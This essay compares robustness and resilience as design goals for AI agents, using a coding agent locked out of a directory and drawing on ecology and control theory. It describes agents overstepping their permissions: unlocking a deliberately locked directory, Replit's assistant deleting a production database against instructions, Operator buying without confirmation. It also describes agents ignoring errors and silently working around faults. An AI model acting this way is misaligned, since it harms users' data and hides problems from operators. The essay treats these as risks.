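# Robustness versus resilience as design goals for AI agents facing novelty

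## What it means to resist novelty, to degrade and to recover

Robustness and resilience are design goals for systems that must work under conditions nobody fully foresaw. A robust system keeps meeting its original requirements under a stated set of disturbances. A resilient system limits the damage when it fails and then returns to acceptable operation, changing how it works if necessary. Ecologists, control engineers and infrastructure planners worked on both goals long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and changes its surroundings in pursuit of a task. It will eventually meet conditions its designers did not anticipate.

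Consider a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on somebody's computer. A user asks it to analyse some data and save the results in a certain directory, as it has done many times before. Today the directory is read-only: programs can open the files in it but cannot add or change any. The agent finishes the analysis, tries to write the file and gets an error. It could now do one of four things:

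- Carry on by an equivalent route. The user's instructions name a backup folder, and the agent saves the complete results there.
- Deliver part of the result. The agent puts the main figures into its reply and leaves out the large files.
- Stop and report. The agent tells the user that it cannot write to the directory, and waits.
- Change the permissions. The agent has administrator rights, so it makes the directory writable and saves the file as planned.

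Changing the permissions completes the task, and if the directory became read-only by accident, it may even be what the user wanted. But an administrator may have locked the directory on purpose, say to protect a backup, and the agent can't tell which from the error message alone. This example is invented, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents of the same type. Replit's assistant deleted a production database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

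Researchers describe agents like this one with a few symbols. At step $t$ the surroundings are in a state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which usually reveals only part of that state, and takes an action $a_t$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A transition function $T$ gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward $r_t$ scores each step, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

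$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t} r_u \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the example, the state includes the directory's permissions, the observation is an error message, and the reward might be 1 if the results file ends up in the directory and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the agent gets 1 for changing the permissions and 0 for stopping to report.

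### Perturbation and novelty

A perturbation is any change in the agent's inputs, tools or surroundings that could disturb its behaviour, such as a slow disk. Novelty is a perturbation that breaks an assumption on which the agent's usual way of working depends. For example, a read-only directory is novel for an agent that assumes it has write access, but not for one that sends its results by e-mail.

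Novelty is relative to an agent's strategy. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a region where kelp fouls its propellers, rock formations are unfamiliar and chemicals from a volcanic vent wear down its batteries. These conditions are novel only relative to the vehicle's expertise. A change in the colour of the landscape, by contrast, might make no difference to a vehicle whose task is to collect objects. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same criterion, counting conditions as novel if they violate the designer's explicit or implicit assumptions or lie outside the training data.

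A formal version comes from Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They take the set $E_t$ of all states the agent has experienced up to time $t$, and a function $D$ that measures how dissimilar two states are for the task at hand. A new state $s'$ counts as novel if

$$\min_{s \in E_t} D(s, s') > \delta,$$

that is, if even the most similar past state differs from it by more than a threshold $\delta$. Boult and colleagues apply this test once to the world and once to what the agent can observe of it. They add agent novelty, where the agent itself registers that something does not fit. These can disagree. After somebody locks the directory, the world has changed, but the agent's observations stay the same until it tries to write. If the agent then skips over the error message and tells the user that all went well, Boult and colleagues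 would class the novelty as ignored.

Novelty in this formal sense need not do any harm. Boult and colleagues measure harm as regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. They tested this on CartPole, a standard problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulates both pushes one step ahead, picks the better one and never updates its internal physics. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole, the agent kept simulating with the old values and, within reasonable limits, balanced the pole as well as before. When they added a steady sideways force on the cart, performance fell, and it fell further as the force grew. This is because a sideways force changes which push is the right one, while a moderate change in gravity mostly does not. Once the sideways force exceeded the agent's own push, no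 strategy could keep the pole upright.

Boult and colleagues call a harmless change of this type a managed novelty. Under the narrower definition above, it is only a perturbation, because the agent's success never depended on the assumption that broke. The narrower definition suits design better because it directs attention to the assumptions behind a strategy, but designers often discover an assumption only when it fails.

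Changes also differ in how much a designer can know about them beforehand. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey on teams of robots, separates stochastic disturbances from out-of-distribution ones. For a stochastic disturbance, the designer has a model but may not know its parameters. For example, the designer may know that sensor noise follows a bell curve but not how wide the curve is. For an out-of-distribution disturbance, the designer has no model or the wrong one. A designer who expects the disk to drop out for unpredictable lengths of time can make the agent retry at growing intervals, but retrying would not help if the agent met a locked directory that the designer did not anticipate.

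David Woods, who helped found the field of resilience engineering after several NASA accidents, similarly distinguishes rare events from what he calls model surprise in *Dr. David D. Woods*, a 2021 interview in Increment. People underestimate how often rare events occur. Woods's example is Houston, which had a "one-in-500-year" flood three years in a row. Better statistics would help with floods because they are a known kind of event, but not with model surprise, where the world no longer matches the model used to calculate the odds.

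### Robustness, degradation, recovery and adaptation

Robustness is the capacity to keep meeting the original requirements under a stated set of perturbations. A claim of robustness is hard to test if the perturbations aren't stated, and too easy to satisfy if the requirements can change. For example, suppose an agent finds a directory locked and saves everything to a backup folder instead. The agent is robust to the locked directory if the requirement was to give the user complete results, but it has failed if another program expects the file in the original location.

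Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually as conditions worsen instead of collapsing. The agent that delivers only the main figures has degraded gracefully. Recovery is the return to acceptable operation after a failure. Stopping to report makes the failure soft, meaning bounded, visible and recoverable, but the agent does not recover until the user unlocks the directory or names another one.

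Adaptation is a change in how the system works, and it can serve any of these ends. Langley divides it into monitoring, which detects that observations no longer match expectations; diagnosis, which looks for the cause; and repair, which revises the part of the agent's expertise that proved wrong. An agent that changes the directory's permissions has monitored and diagnosed correctly, but it then repairs the directory instead of its own plan.

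Published definitions draw these boundaries in different places. In *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) a robust system tolerates a disturbance without changing its decisions, and a system that changes them is adaptable, so a switch to the backup folder would count as adaptability. Rabanser and colleagues, on the other hand, include retries and fallbacks under robustness. They measure it as the agent's success rate under injected faults divided by its normal success rate, with 1 as the maximum:

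$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that completes 80 tasks in normal conditions and 60 of them under faults scores 0.75, the ratio of the two. An agent that stops and reports the fault loses points on this measure just as one that crashes does. Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of violations separately and leave it out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

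The choice of definition affects what developers reward. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, defines resilience as a combination of withstanding, adapting and recovering. One of its metrics is the share of multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from initial errors by itself. Under this metric, an agent could count as successful if it unlocked the directory and saved its file, but not if it asked the user first.

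### Woods's four senses of resilience

Confusion about the word "resilience" predates AI agents. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts its technical uses into four groups. The first, rebound, is the return to equilibrium after a shock. The second is robustness, which some authors simply call "resilience". The slides *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2022) tie robustness to disruptions that engineers have modelled well. The third, graceful extensibility, is the capacity to stretch performance when a surprise pushes a system past its normal limits. Its opposite is brittleness, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes as a rapid collapse of performance beyond those limits. The fourth, sustained adaptability, is the capacity to keep adapting over many cycles of change, and is more a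 property of a whole network's architecture than of a single response.

All four can occur when an agent is locked out of a directory. The agent rebounds if the user restores write access and it finishes the job. It is robust if it can use a backup folder named in advance. It shows graceful extensibility if it has no prepared alternative, finds that it may attach files to the project's task list, and does so. Sustained adaptability would show over months, as the team keeps revising what its agents check and whom they can ask while the computer systems around them change.

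The word "resilience" misleads when someone demonstrates one of these capacities and claims another. We can't tell from a backup folder how the agent will behave when the backup is locked too. Official language makes this mistake easier. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) condenses the definitions of the US standards agency NIST into one that covers preparing for disruption, withstanding it, running in a degraded state and recovering in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act frames robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, which nearly merges the two terms.

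Measurements suggest that an agent can be strong in one of these capacities and weak in another. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured rebound, robustness (as stability of behaviour) and graceful extensibility separately in ten agent systems on 400 simulated household tasks. Two of the systems, Reflexion and CoPAL, had similar success rates (56.3% and 55.8%), but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Systems that did well on one metric usually did worse on another. The study left out sustained adaptability, which is hard to observe within a single task.

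### Where robotics draws the line

Prorok and colleagues draw a sharper distinction. They call a robot team robust if it withstands adverse conditions without changing its structure. A resilient team transforms itself to withstand or overcome unexpected and unmodelled disturbances, by reconfiguring, adapting or growing. Robust design therefore protects a function's efficiency, while resilient design protects its existence. They take this idea partly from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who distinguished how quickly a system returns to one equilibrium from how much disturbance it can absorb.

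They then classify methods by when the system deals with the disturbance. Let $f$ be the objective, let $x$ be the system's decisions, and let $\phi$ describe the disturbance. A pre-operative method fixes $\phi$ in advance and maximises $f(x \mid \phi)$. An intra-operative method revises both $\phi$ and $x$ during operation. A post-operative method learns a better $\phi$ afterwards from recorded data. For the coding agent, these would be the backup folder, a detour it works out during the task, and its developers' review of the logs.

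No method applied before operation begins can therefore deal with an out-of-distribution disturbance, because such a disturbance is by definition missing from the designer's model. Preparation also has a drawback when nothing happens, because a team built to withstand five hostile robots takes the same precautions whether it meets five or none.

However, the definition of resilience combines the designer's ignorance of a disturbance with a change in the system's structure, and either can occur without the other. The CartPole agent met a gravity that its model did not include and changed nothing. Holder and colleagues describe the same pattern in SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on novelty, where some agents that could not adapt kept working because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. Conversely, a robot team could well rearrange itself after losing a member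 by following a plan that its designers wrote beforehand. It is therefore safer to ask separately what the designer knew and what the system does. An agent may withstand a change of unknown kind, but its designer could not have promised this in advance.

### One budget for two goals

Designers have to decide how far an agent should rely on continuing to work when conditions change, and how far on keeping its failures small and reversible. They can't maximize both, because both goals draw on the same testing, spare capacity and freedom to act.

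Testing for robustness means running the agent against a list of perturbations, such as reworded instructions, reordered data fields and tools that time out. Testing for recovery means letting the agent fail and watching what happens next. Woods told Increment that NASA's Mission Control rehearsed anomalies to practise teamwork during unanticipated events, rather than to prepare for a specific failure. The two kinds of testing compete for time. The SAIL-ON teams found a related trade-off inside the agent, where detecting novelty and coping with it compete for resources. They also found that coping well did not directly depend on detecting novelty accurately.

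Spare capacity is easy to cut because it looks idle. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that the capacity to adapt has to exist before a disruption, and that pressure to work faster and more cheaply gradually reduces it. The paper draws on work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who showed that highly optimised systems are robust to the perturbations their designers planned for but fragile to others. For the coding agent, spare capacity might be time left before a deadline, an unused storage account or a colleague who answers messages.

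Freedom to act is the hardest of the three to divide. Broad rights help an agent find its own detours, so it completes its task under more kinds of disturbance, but they also let it unlock the directory. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) repeats Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world in their model while they are in a different one, and adds that the consequences are larger when the agents are more capable. An agent with narrower rights can do less damage, but it will also stop at obstacles it could safely have gone around, and someone has to be available to answer when it asks.

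## What ecologists mean by resilience

Prorok and colleagues took their idea of resilient robot teams partly from ecology. The distinction began there with a criticism by Holling (1973), who argued in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* that ecologists had inherited from physics a habit of studying systems close to equilibrium. That habit suits a device engineered for a specific task under predictable conditions, where the main concerns are how constant its performance is and how fast it corrects small departures. But forests and fisheries keep meeting conditions nobody predicted, and Holling thought it mattered more whether they persist at all.

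Holling therefore separated stability from resilience. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is how much change a system can absorb while the relationships between its populations stay the same. Holling later renamed both concepts in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience, the new name for stability, is the speed of return to a single equilibrium after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different stable state. A system with only one stable state always returns to it, so there is little to measure except the speed of return.

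Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the fir forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare between outbreaks. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of dry years. It kills most of the mature fir but spares much of the spruce and all of the birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back. The forest has very low stability in Holling's sense because budworm numbers swing wildly, but it has high resilience because those swings keep all the species in the forest.

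The lake trout of Lake Michigan were the opposite case. From 1898 to 1940 the catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were almost extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that reached the lake through a canal, although there were very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had already used up the population's resilience without any visible effect on the catch, so a small extra loss was enough to cause the collapse.

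### A lake with two stable states

A basin of attraction is the set of states from which a system returns to a given stable state. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two hollows separated by a ridge, which represents the threshold between basins. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the bottom of its hollow, but a push over the ridge sends it into the other one.

Shallow lakes are the standard example. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how a lake can keep itself either clear or turbid. In a clear lake, underwater plants take up nutrients and keep the sediment in place. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare sediment. Without plants to hide in, the tiny animals that eat algae fall prey to fish, and the algae multiply.

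*Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* gives a simple model of such a lake. Let $X_t$ be the phosphorus in the water in scaled units, and let $u_t$ be the phosphorus that people add:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t - bX_t + \frac{X_t^{\,q}}{1+X_t^{\,q}} + u_t$$

The lake loses a share $b$ of its phosphorus at each step, while some phosphorus returns from the sediment. The amount that returns is tiny when the water is clean, then climbs steeply and levels off as phosphorus builds up.

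With $q = 2$ and $b = 0.55$, if the inflow rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until the inflow passes about 0.083. Phosphorus then climbs from about 0.34 to about 1.28, and the lake turns turbid. The water clears again only once the inflow drops below about 0.047, so reducing it to 0.08 isn't enough. At any inflow between 0.047 and 0.083, the lake can be clear or turbid, depending on which it was before. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

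A lake that sheds phosphorus more slowly may never recover by itself. With no inflow, the phosphorus level stays constant only at zero and at the solutions of $bX^2 - X + b = 0$. For $b = 0.42$, the smaller solution, about 0.54, is the threshold. A lake that starts below it clears, and one that starts above it stays turbid. If $b$ is greater than 0.5, the equation has no real solution, and the lake always clears eventually.

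Ecologists disagree about how often real ecosystems behave like this. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, a study of algae in shallow lakes, cites a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, very few of which met the criteria for a true regime shift. It also cites a large meta-analysis in which thresholds were rarely detectable and gradual change was the most common response. The mathematics of basins is still sound, but whether a particular system has more than one basin has to be tested empirically.

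### Fast recovery with a narrow basin

Engineering and ecological resilience can point in opposite directions, and one equation is enough to show it. Let $x$ be the condition of some system, where 1 is healthy and 0 is collapsed:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(1-x)(x-a)$$

Both 0 and 1 are stable, and $a$ is the threshold between them. The right-hand side is positive between $a$ and 1, so $x$ rises towards 1 there, and negative between 0 and $a$, where $x$ falls towards 0. The constant $r$ sets the overall speed. The slope of the right-hand side at $x = 1$ is $-r(1-a)$, so a small deviation from 1 shrinks in proportion to $e^{-r(1-a)t}$. The return rate is therefore $r(1-a)$, while the basin extends $1-a$ below the healthy state.

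| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed $r$ | 10 | 1 |
| Threshold $a$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Return rate $r(1-a)$ | 2 | 0.8 |
| Time to halve a small deviation | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Basin width $1-a$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After a push from 1 to 0.7 | sinks to 0.01 in about 1.2 time units | climbs to 0.99 in about 5.4 time units |

System A would do better in a test with small pushes, because it recovers two and a half times as fast. But the push to 0.7 destroys system A, because 0.7 is below its threshold of 0.8. System B recovers from the same push, though it takes a long time.

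The difference in resilience between the two systems also depends on the kind of disturbance. Holling (1973) proposed measuring resilience by the size of the basin and by the height of the lowest point on its rim. The second measure indicates how much the forces on the system must change before every path leads to extinction. A steady drain, such as a constant harvest, changes those forces directly. If we subtract a constant from $dx/dt$, system A collapses once the drain exceeds about 0.090 per time unit and system B once it exceeds about 0.105. The two systems are nearly equal under a steady drain, although B's basin is four times as wide. When we state how much disturbance a system can absorb, we therefore have to specify whether the disturbance is one-time or sustained.

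### When managers suppress variation

Holling's more controversial claim, made with Meffe in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996), is that a system becomes less resilient when managers reduce its natural range of variation. Holling and Meffe also describe how management changes. After some early success, an agency cuts its research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling the system more efficiently, while society comes to depend on that control. Their remedy, which they call a "Golden Rule", is to retain critical types and ranges of natural variation.

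Holling (1996) gives the grasslands of east and south Africa as an example. Wild herds grazed them in short, intense bursts, which favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Between bursts, more productive grasses that don't survive drought had the advantage. Ranchers replaced this pattern with moderate, constant grazing. The land produced more in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and woody shrubs could now replace the grasses after a drought that the old mixture would have survived.

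Budworm control followed a similar course. In the 1950s and 1960s, managers in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide. Fewer trees died, and the pulp industry built more mills. Moderate infestation persisted across an increasingly uniform forest, leaving the forest open to a worse outbreak than any before. In the late 1970s, an inventory of New Brunswick's forests showed too little timber for the existing mills. However, Holling also blames past harvesting and doesn't compare the sprayed forests with unsprayed ones, so we can't tell from his account how much of the shortage came from spraying.

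Firefighting shows a different way that control can leave only the worst events. The US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, according to *The fire suppression bias*, and the 1% that escape account for 98% of the burned area. Crews succeed mostly in moderate weather, so the remaining fires burn under extreme conditions. In the simulations in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, this selection effect was larger over a human lifespan than the effect of accumulated fuel or climate change alone. It would occur even if the forest's basin of attraction stayed the same.

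*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct test, using models. It simulates a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, with and without a manager who smooths out short-term variation. The lake is modelled on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, it stays clear below a phosphorus load of 1.47 grams per square metre per year, cycles at loads between 1.47 and 1.84, and is turbid above that. When the manager slightly adjusted the discharge from a sewage plant to offset recent shocks, variation over periods shorter than about six years decreased, but slower variation increased, and the lake left its clear state at a lower load than it did without the manager.

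The fishery and the rangeland gave similar results. The fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate when the manager smoothed either environmental shocks or the catch. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so extra fishing may have caused some of the damage in that case. When the rangeland manager controlled woody plants to keep the grass steady, the grass collapsed at a lower cattle density. When the manager instead allowed more year-to-year variation to reduce longer-term variation, the grass stayed abundant at every cattle density simulated.

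Slow variation is dangerous because it pushes in the same direction for a long time. System A survives a push from 1 to 0.85, and it survives a second push of the same size if it has recovered from the first. If the second push comes immediately, it takes the system to 0.70 and destroys it.

In the lake model, and in the fishery where the manager smoothed only the shocks, the equations without noise stayed the same, so the basins did not shrink. The shocks changed their timing and carried the system over the threshold more easily. Carpenter and colleagues call the result a smaller "safe operating space", a narrower range of loads or harvests at which the system stays in its good state. The African grasslands are closer to a literal change in the basin, since steady grazing altered which species were there.

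Suppressing variation can sometimes work well. Warm-blooded animals hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit (Holling, 1996). They can survive a range of internal temperatures of only about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 40 for cold-blooded land animals. But birds and mammals can stay active in places where cold-blooded animals can't. They regulate their temperature with five overlapping mechanisms, from sweating to burning energy for heat, none of which is especially efficient. Holling contrasts this with agencies that rely on one efficient control and lose touch with what they are controlling.

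This suggests that the effect of control depends on how it works and on where the suppressed variation goes. Holling and Meffe's theory is hard to test at that level of detail. In *The pathology of command and control*, Cox (2016) argues that even its founding texts state it informally and inconsistently, and breaks it into causal steps that others can check one at a time.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

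Ecologists cannot find the edge of a real lake's basin of attraction by pushing the lake over it, so they have looked for signs that such a threshold is near. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the threshold.

The equation above shows why. Keep $r$ at 1 and let system B's threshold $a$ creep up from 0.2 to 0.9. The return rate $\lambda = r(1-a)$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and it would reach zero at the moment when the threshold met the healthy state. Now suppose that small random shocks hit the system and that we measure it once per time unit. A share $e^{-\lambda}$ of each deviation is left at the next measurement. For small deviations this gives

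$$\text{autocorrelation} = e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-e^{-2\lambda}},$$

where autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. As $\lambda$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.45 to 0.90 and the variance becomes 4.4 times as large. An observer can see both without knowing where the threshold is.

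We can therefore infer something about the basin from return speed, but only when we compare a system with its own past. System A's autocorrelation of 0.14 looks much healthier than B's original 0.45, although A's basin is a quarter as wide.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested these signs on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake at first, and it also held 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced more than a thousand young. For comparison, the team used a nearby lake that bass already dominated. Over three summers, sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, which indicates algae, every five minutes. By late summer 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton. More than a year earlier, chlorophyll in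 the altered lake had become more variable at times, its return rate had dropped close to zero, and its variation had shifted towards slower swings. The comparison lake showed no such pattern.

The warning came before the change was complete, which doesn't mean that it came in time to prevent it. Carpenter and colleagues say that the signs appeared while the transition was under way, and they didn't test whether removing the bass at that point would have reversed it. They had also made detection as easy as they could, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison. They list several ways in which the signs can fail:

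- Something pushes the system across the threshold too fast for the signs to develop.
- Measurement errors are large.
- Several nonlinear processes interact and damp the signal.
- An outside shock, or the summing of several ordinary processes, produces a false alarm.

Rising variance also stops working as a warning if managers deliberately hold variance down, as in the 2015 models.

Ordinary monitoring data have been less encouraging than the experiment. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, theory gives more reason to expect these signs in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. Yet O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, as their title states, that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

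### What carries over to agents

The mathematics of basins applies to anything with a state and a rule for how the state changes. An agent with a fixed policy and its surroundings together form such a system, as long as the state includes the agent's memory. Suppose the coding agent re-runs every failed test, each run leaves temporary files behind, and a clean-up job deletes a fixed number of files per hour. While there are few files, the clean-up keeps pace. Once the disk is nearly full, tests start to fail for lack of space, the agent re-runs them more often, and the disk stays full. This invented system has two stable states with a threshold between them. It also has hysteresis, because freeing a little space won't end the loop. These terms apply literally here, and an engineer could measure the properties they describe.

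Holling (1973) admitted that measuring a basin takes an immense amount of knowledge about the system. Engineers have an advantage over ecologists here because they can copy an agent into a test environment, push it, watch what happens, reset it and push harder. This maps the basin only for the pushes someone thinks to try, and only in the test environment. If a software update changes what a command does, the transition function $T$ changes, and the old map may no longer apply.

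Distance is harder to define for an agent than for a fish population. The size of a fish population is a single number, so a push of 0.3 has a definite size. The state of an agent and its surroundings has no obvious scale. Deleting a thousand temporary files may be harmless, while deleting the only copy of one file may be a disaster. Basin width is therefore undefined until someone chooses what to measure.

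Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts from ecology and judged the general term "stability" too ambiguous to be useful. They use "resilience" to mean the return to a reference state, which is closer to Holling's engineering resilience than to his ecological resilience. They recommend that any claim about stability specify six things: the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale, and the time scale. Saying that the coding agent is resilient leaves out all six. A complete claim might be that free disk space on one machine, with one agent running, returns to 20 gigabytes within an hour after a failed test leaves up to 50 gigabytes of files.

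Critical slowing down also applies to agents when change is gradual. If the disk fills up over several weeks, the agent may take longer and longer to recover from failed tests, which its operators could track. If somebody locks a directory between one step and the next, the operators get no such warning. Much of the novelty an agent meets is probably abrupt like this, and abrupt change is the first failure on Carpenter and colleagues' list.

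The idea that resilience is good carries over only as an analogy. An ecosystem has no designer and no assigned task. Holling compares evolution to a game in which the only payoff is to stay in the game, and by that standard persistence is success. But a turbid lake persists too, and Holling counts insect pests among the most resilient systems because they are hard to wipe out. The collapsed state of system A is also very resilient, because someone has to lift A from 0 to above 0.8 to rescue it, whereas B needs only 0.2. The coding agent's full disk is a bad state of this type, as is a habit of unlocking directories that returns after every correction. Ecology doesn't determine which states are acceptable for an agent, so the designer has to decide, then try to widen the basins around those states and shrink the others.

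The advice to preserve variation applies only partly to AI agents. One reason Carpenter and colleagues (2015) give for it is that moderate stress makes living systems hardier. An agent with a fixed policy doesn't become hardier when it meets faults, unless it keeps a memory of them or its developers use them to improve it. The argument about lost information applies more directly. If an agent silently works around every small fault, its operators never see that the faults are becoming more frequent.

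Carpenter and colleagues also point to Bode's law, a conservation law from control engineering under which variance removed at some frequencies reappears at others. The law holds for linear systems, and they know of no equally complete theory for nonlinear ones. An agent that writes and runs programs is not linear, so its developers would have to test whether smoothing out its small failures makes its rare failures worse.

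## Robustness and resilience as two optimisation problems

A designer who wants to keep an agent within acceptable states has to decide how many resources to devote to this and what to give up for it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, treats such a decision as an optimisation problem, with a quantity to minimise and requirements to meet. It has standard formulations for robustness but still lacks formal notions of resilience, according to the review *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025). *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) measures resilience by the number of disturbances needed to make a strategy fail, which would be a form of robustness under the definitions used here.

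In *Resilient Control*, Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020) wrote robustness and resilience as two optimisation problems that can be compared term by term. In their account, a resilient system relaxes its requirements when a disturbance makes them too difficult or impossible to meet.

### Two ways to treat a requirement

Let $z$ stand for the decisions a designer makes in advance, $J(z)$ for their cost, and $\xi$ for a disturbance. Requirement $i$ holds when $g_i(z,\xi) \le 0$. Robust control solves

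$$\min_{z}\; J(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[g_i(z,\xi) \le 0 \text{ for all } i\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. If $\delta = 0$, every requirement has to hold for every disturbance in the stated set.

Chamon and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. Strict requirements may leave no solution, or only solutions that perform badly even in good conditions. The formulation also does not account for how the system fails in the remaining share $\delta$ of cases, so the system's failures can be rare but catastrophic.

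Resilient control allows violations and charges for them:

$$\min_{z,\,s}\; J(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(s(\xi))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(z,\xi) \le s_i(\xi) \text{ for every } i \text{ and } \xi$$

Here $s_i(\xi)$ is the amount by which requirement $i$ may fail under disturbance $\xi$ (it has nothing to do with the state $s_t$), and $h$ is the charge. To find the best violations, let $P(s)$ be the lowest cost $J$ that the designer can reach when violations of size $s$ are allowed. Larger violations make $P$ smaller. The balance condition is

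$$-\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i(\xi)} = f(\xi)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_i},$$

where $f(\xi)$ is the probability of the disturbance. In words, the designer allows a violation to grow until a little more of it would save exactly as much as it adds in expected charges. This means that requirements that are expensive to meet give way further. Violations are also larger under rare disturbances, because the designer expects to pay for them less often.

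### A worked example

Suppose a team rents computing capacity to run the coding agent's tests and must choose the amount in advance. Demand is 1 unit on 90% of days and 5 units on the other 10%. Renting $z$ units costs $z^2$ per day, and the delays from a shortfall of $s$ units cost $10s^2$.

If the team wants a robust design with $\delta = 0$, it has to rent 5 units, which costs 25. For the resilient design, it minimises

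$$z^2 + 0.1 \times 10\,(5-z)^2 = z^2 + (5-z)^2,$$

which is lowest at $z = 2.5$. The expected total cost is 12.5, half of it for capacity and half for a planned shortfall of 2.5 on busy days. The balance condition gives the same answer. If the team accepts a shortfall of $s$ on busy days, it rents $5-s$ units at a cost of $(5-s)^2$, so a little more shortfall saves $2(5-s)$ per unit. It also adds $0.1 \times 20s = 2s$ in expected charges, and the two are equal at $s = 2.5$.

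The resilient design has a lower average cost, but a busy day costs 68.75 with it and only 25 with the robust design. Its advantage also depends on the estimated probabilities. If 30% of days are busy instead of 10%, its average cost rises to 25 and the advantage disappears.

A robust design can also be very cheap. With $\delta = 0.1$, the team may ignore busy days altogether, so it rents 1 unit:

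| | Robust, $\delta = 0.1$ | Resilient | Robust, $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cost of capacity | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Expected total cost, with shortfalls | 17 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Shortfall at a demand of 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Shortfall at a demand of 9 | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Total cost at a demand of 9 | 641 | 428.75 | 185 |

Chamon and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated problem where a shepherd chooses where to stand. The sheep can be anywhere in a circular field, the shepherd's range of sight covers only 90% of the field's area, and walking away from home takes effort. The robust plan, with $\delta = 0.2$, moves the shepherd only as far as necessary. The resilient plan takes more effort because it puts the shepherd at the centre, where a sheep that wanders out of sight is not far beyond the shepherd's range.

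### Whether a requirement fails, or by how much

Chamon and colleagues also proved that the two problems have different objectives. When they replaced the penalty $h$, which grows with the size of the violation, with a fixed penalty for any violation, the resilient problem had the same solution as a robust problem with some value of $\delta$.

To check this in the example, suppose the team pays a fixed price $c$ for each day with a shortfall. If $c$ is between about 1.1 and 240, renting 1 unit is cheapest, which is the robust design for $\delta = 0.1$. Above 240, renting 5 units is cheapest, which is the robust design for $\delta = 0$. Renting 2.5 units is never cheapest, because a shortfall of 2.5 costs as much as a shortfall of 4.

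In robust control, the penalty therefore depends only on whether a requirement is violated, while in resilient control it depends on the size of the violation. The proof also shows that a designer can move from one to the other by changing the penalty, so Chamon and colleagues describe resilience as a soft version of robustness.

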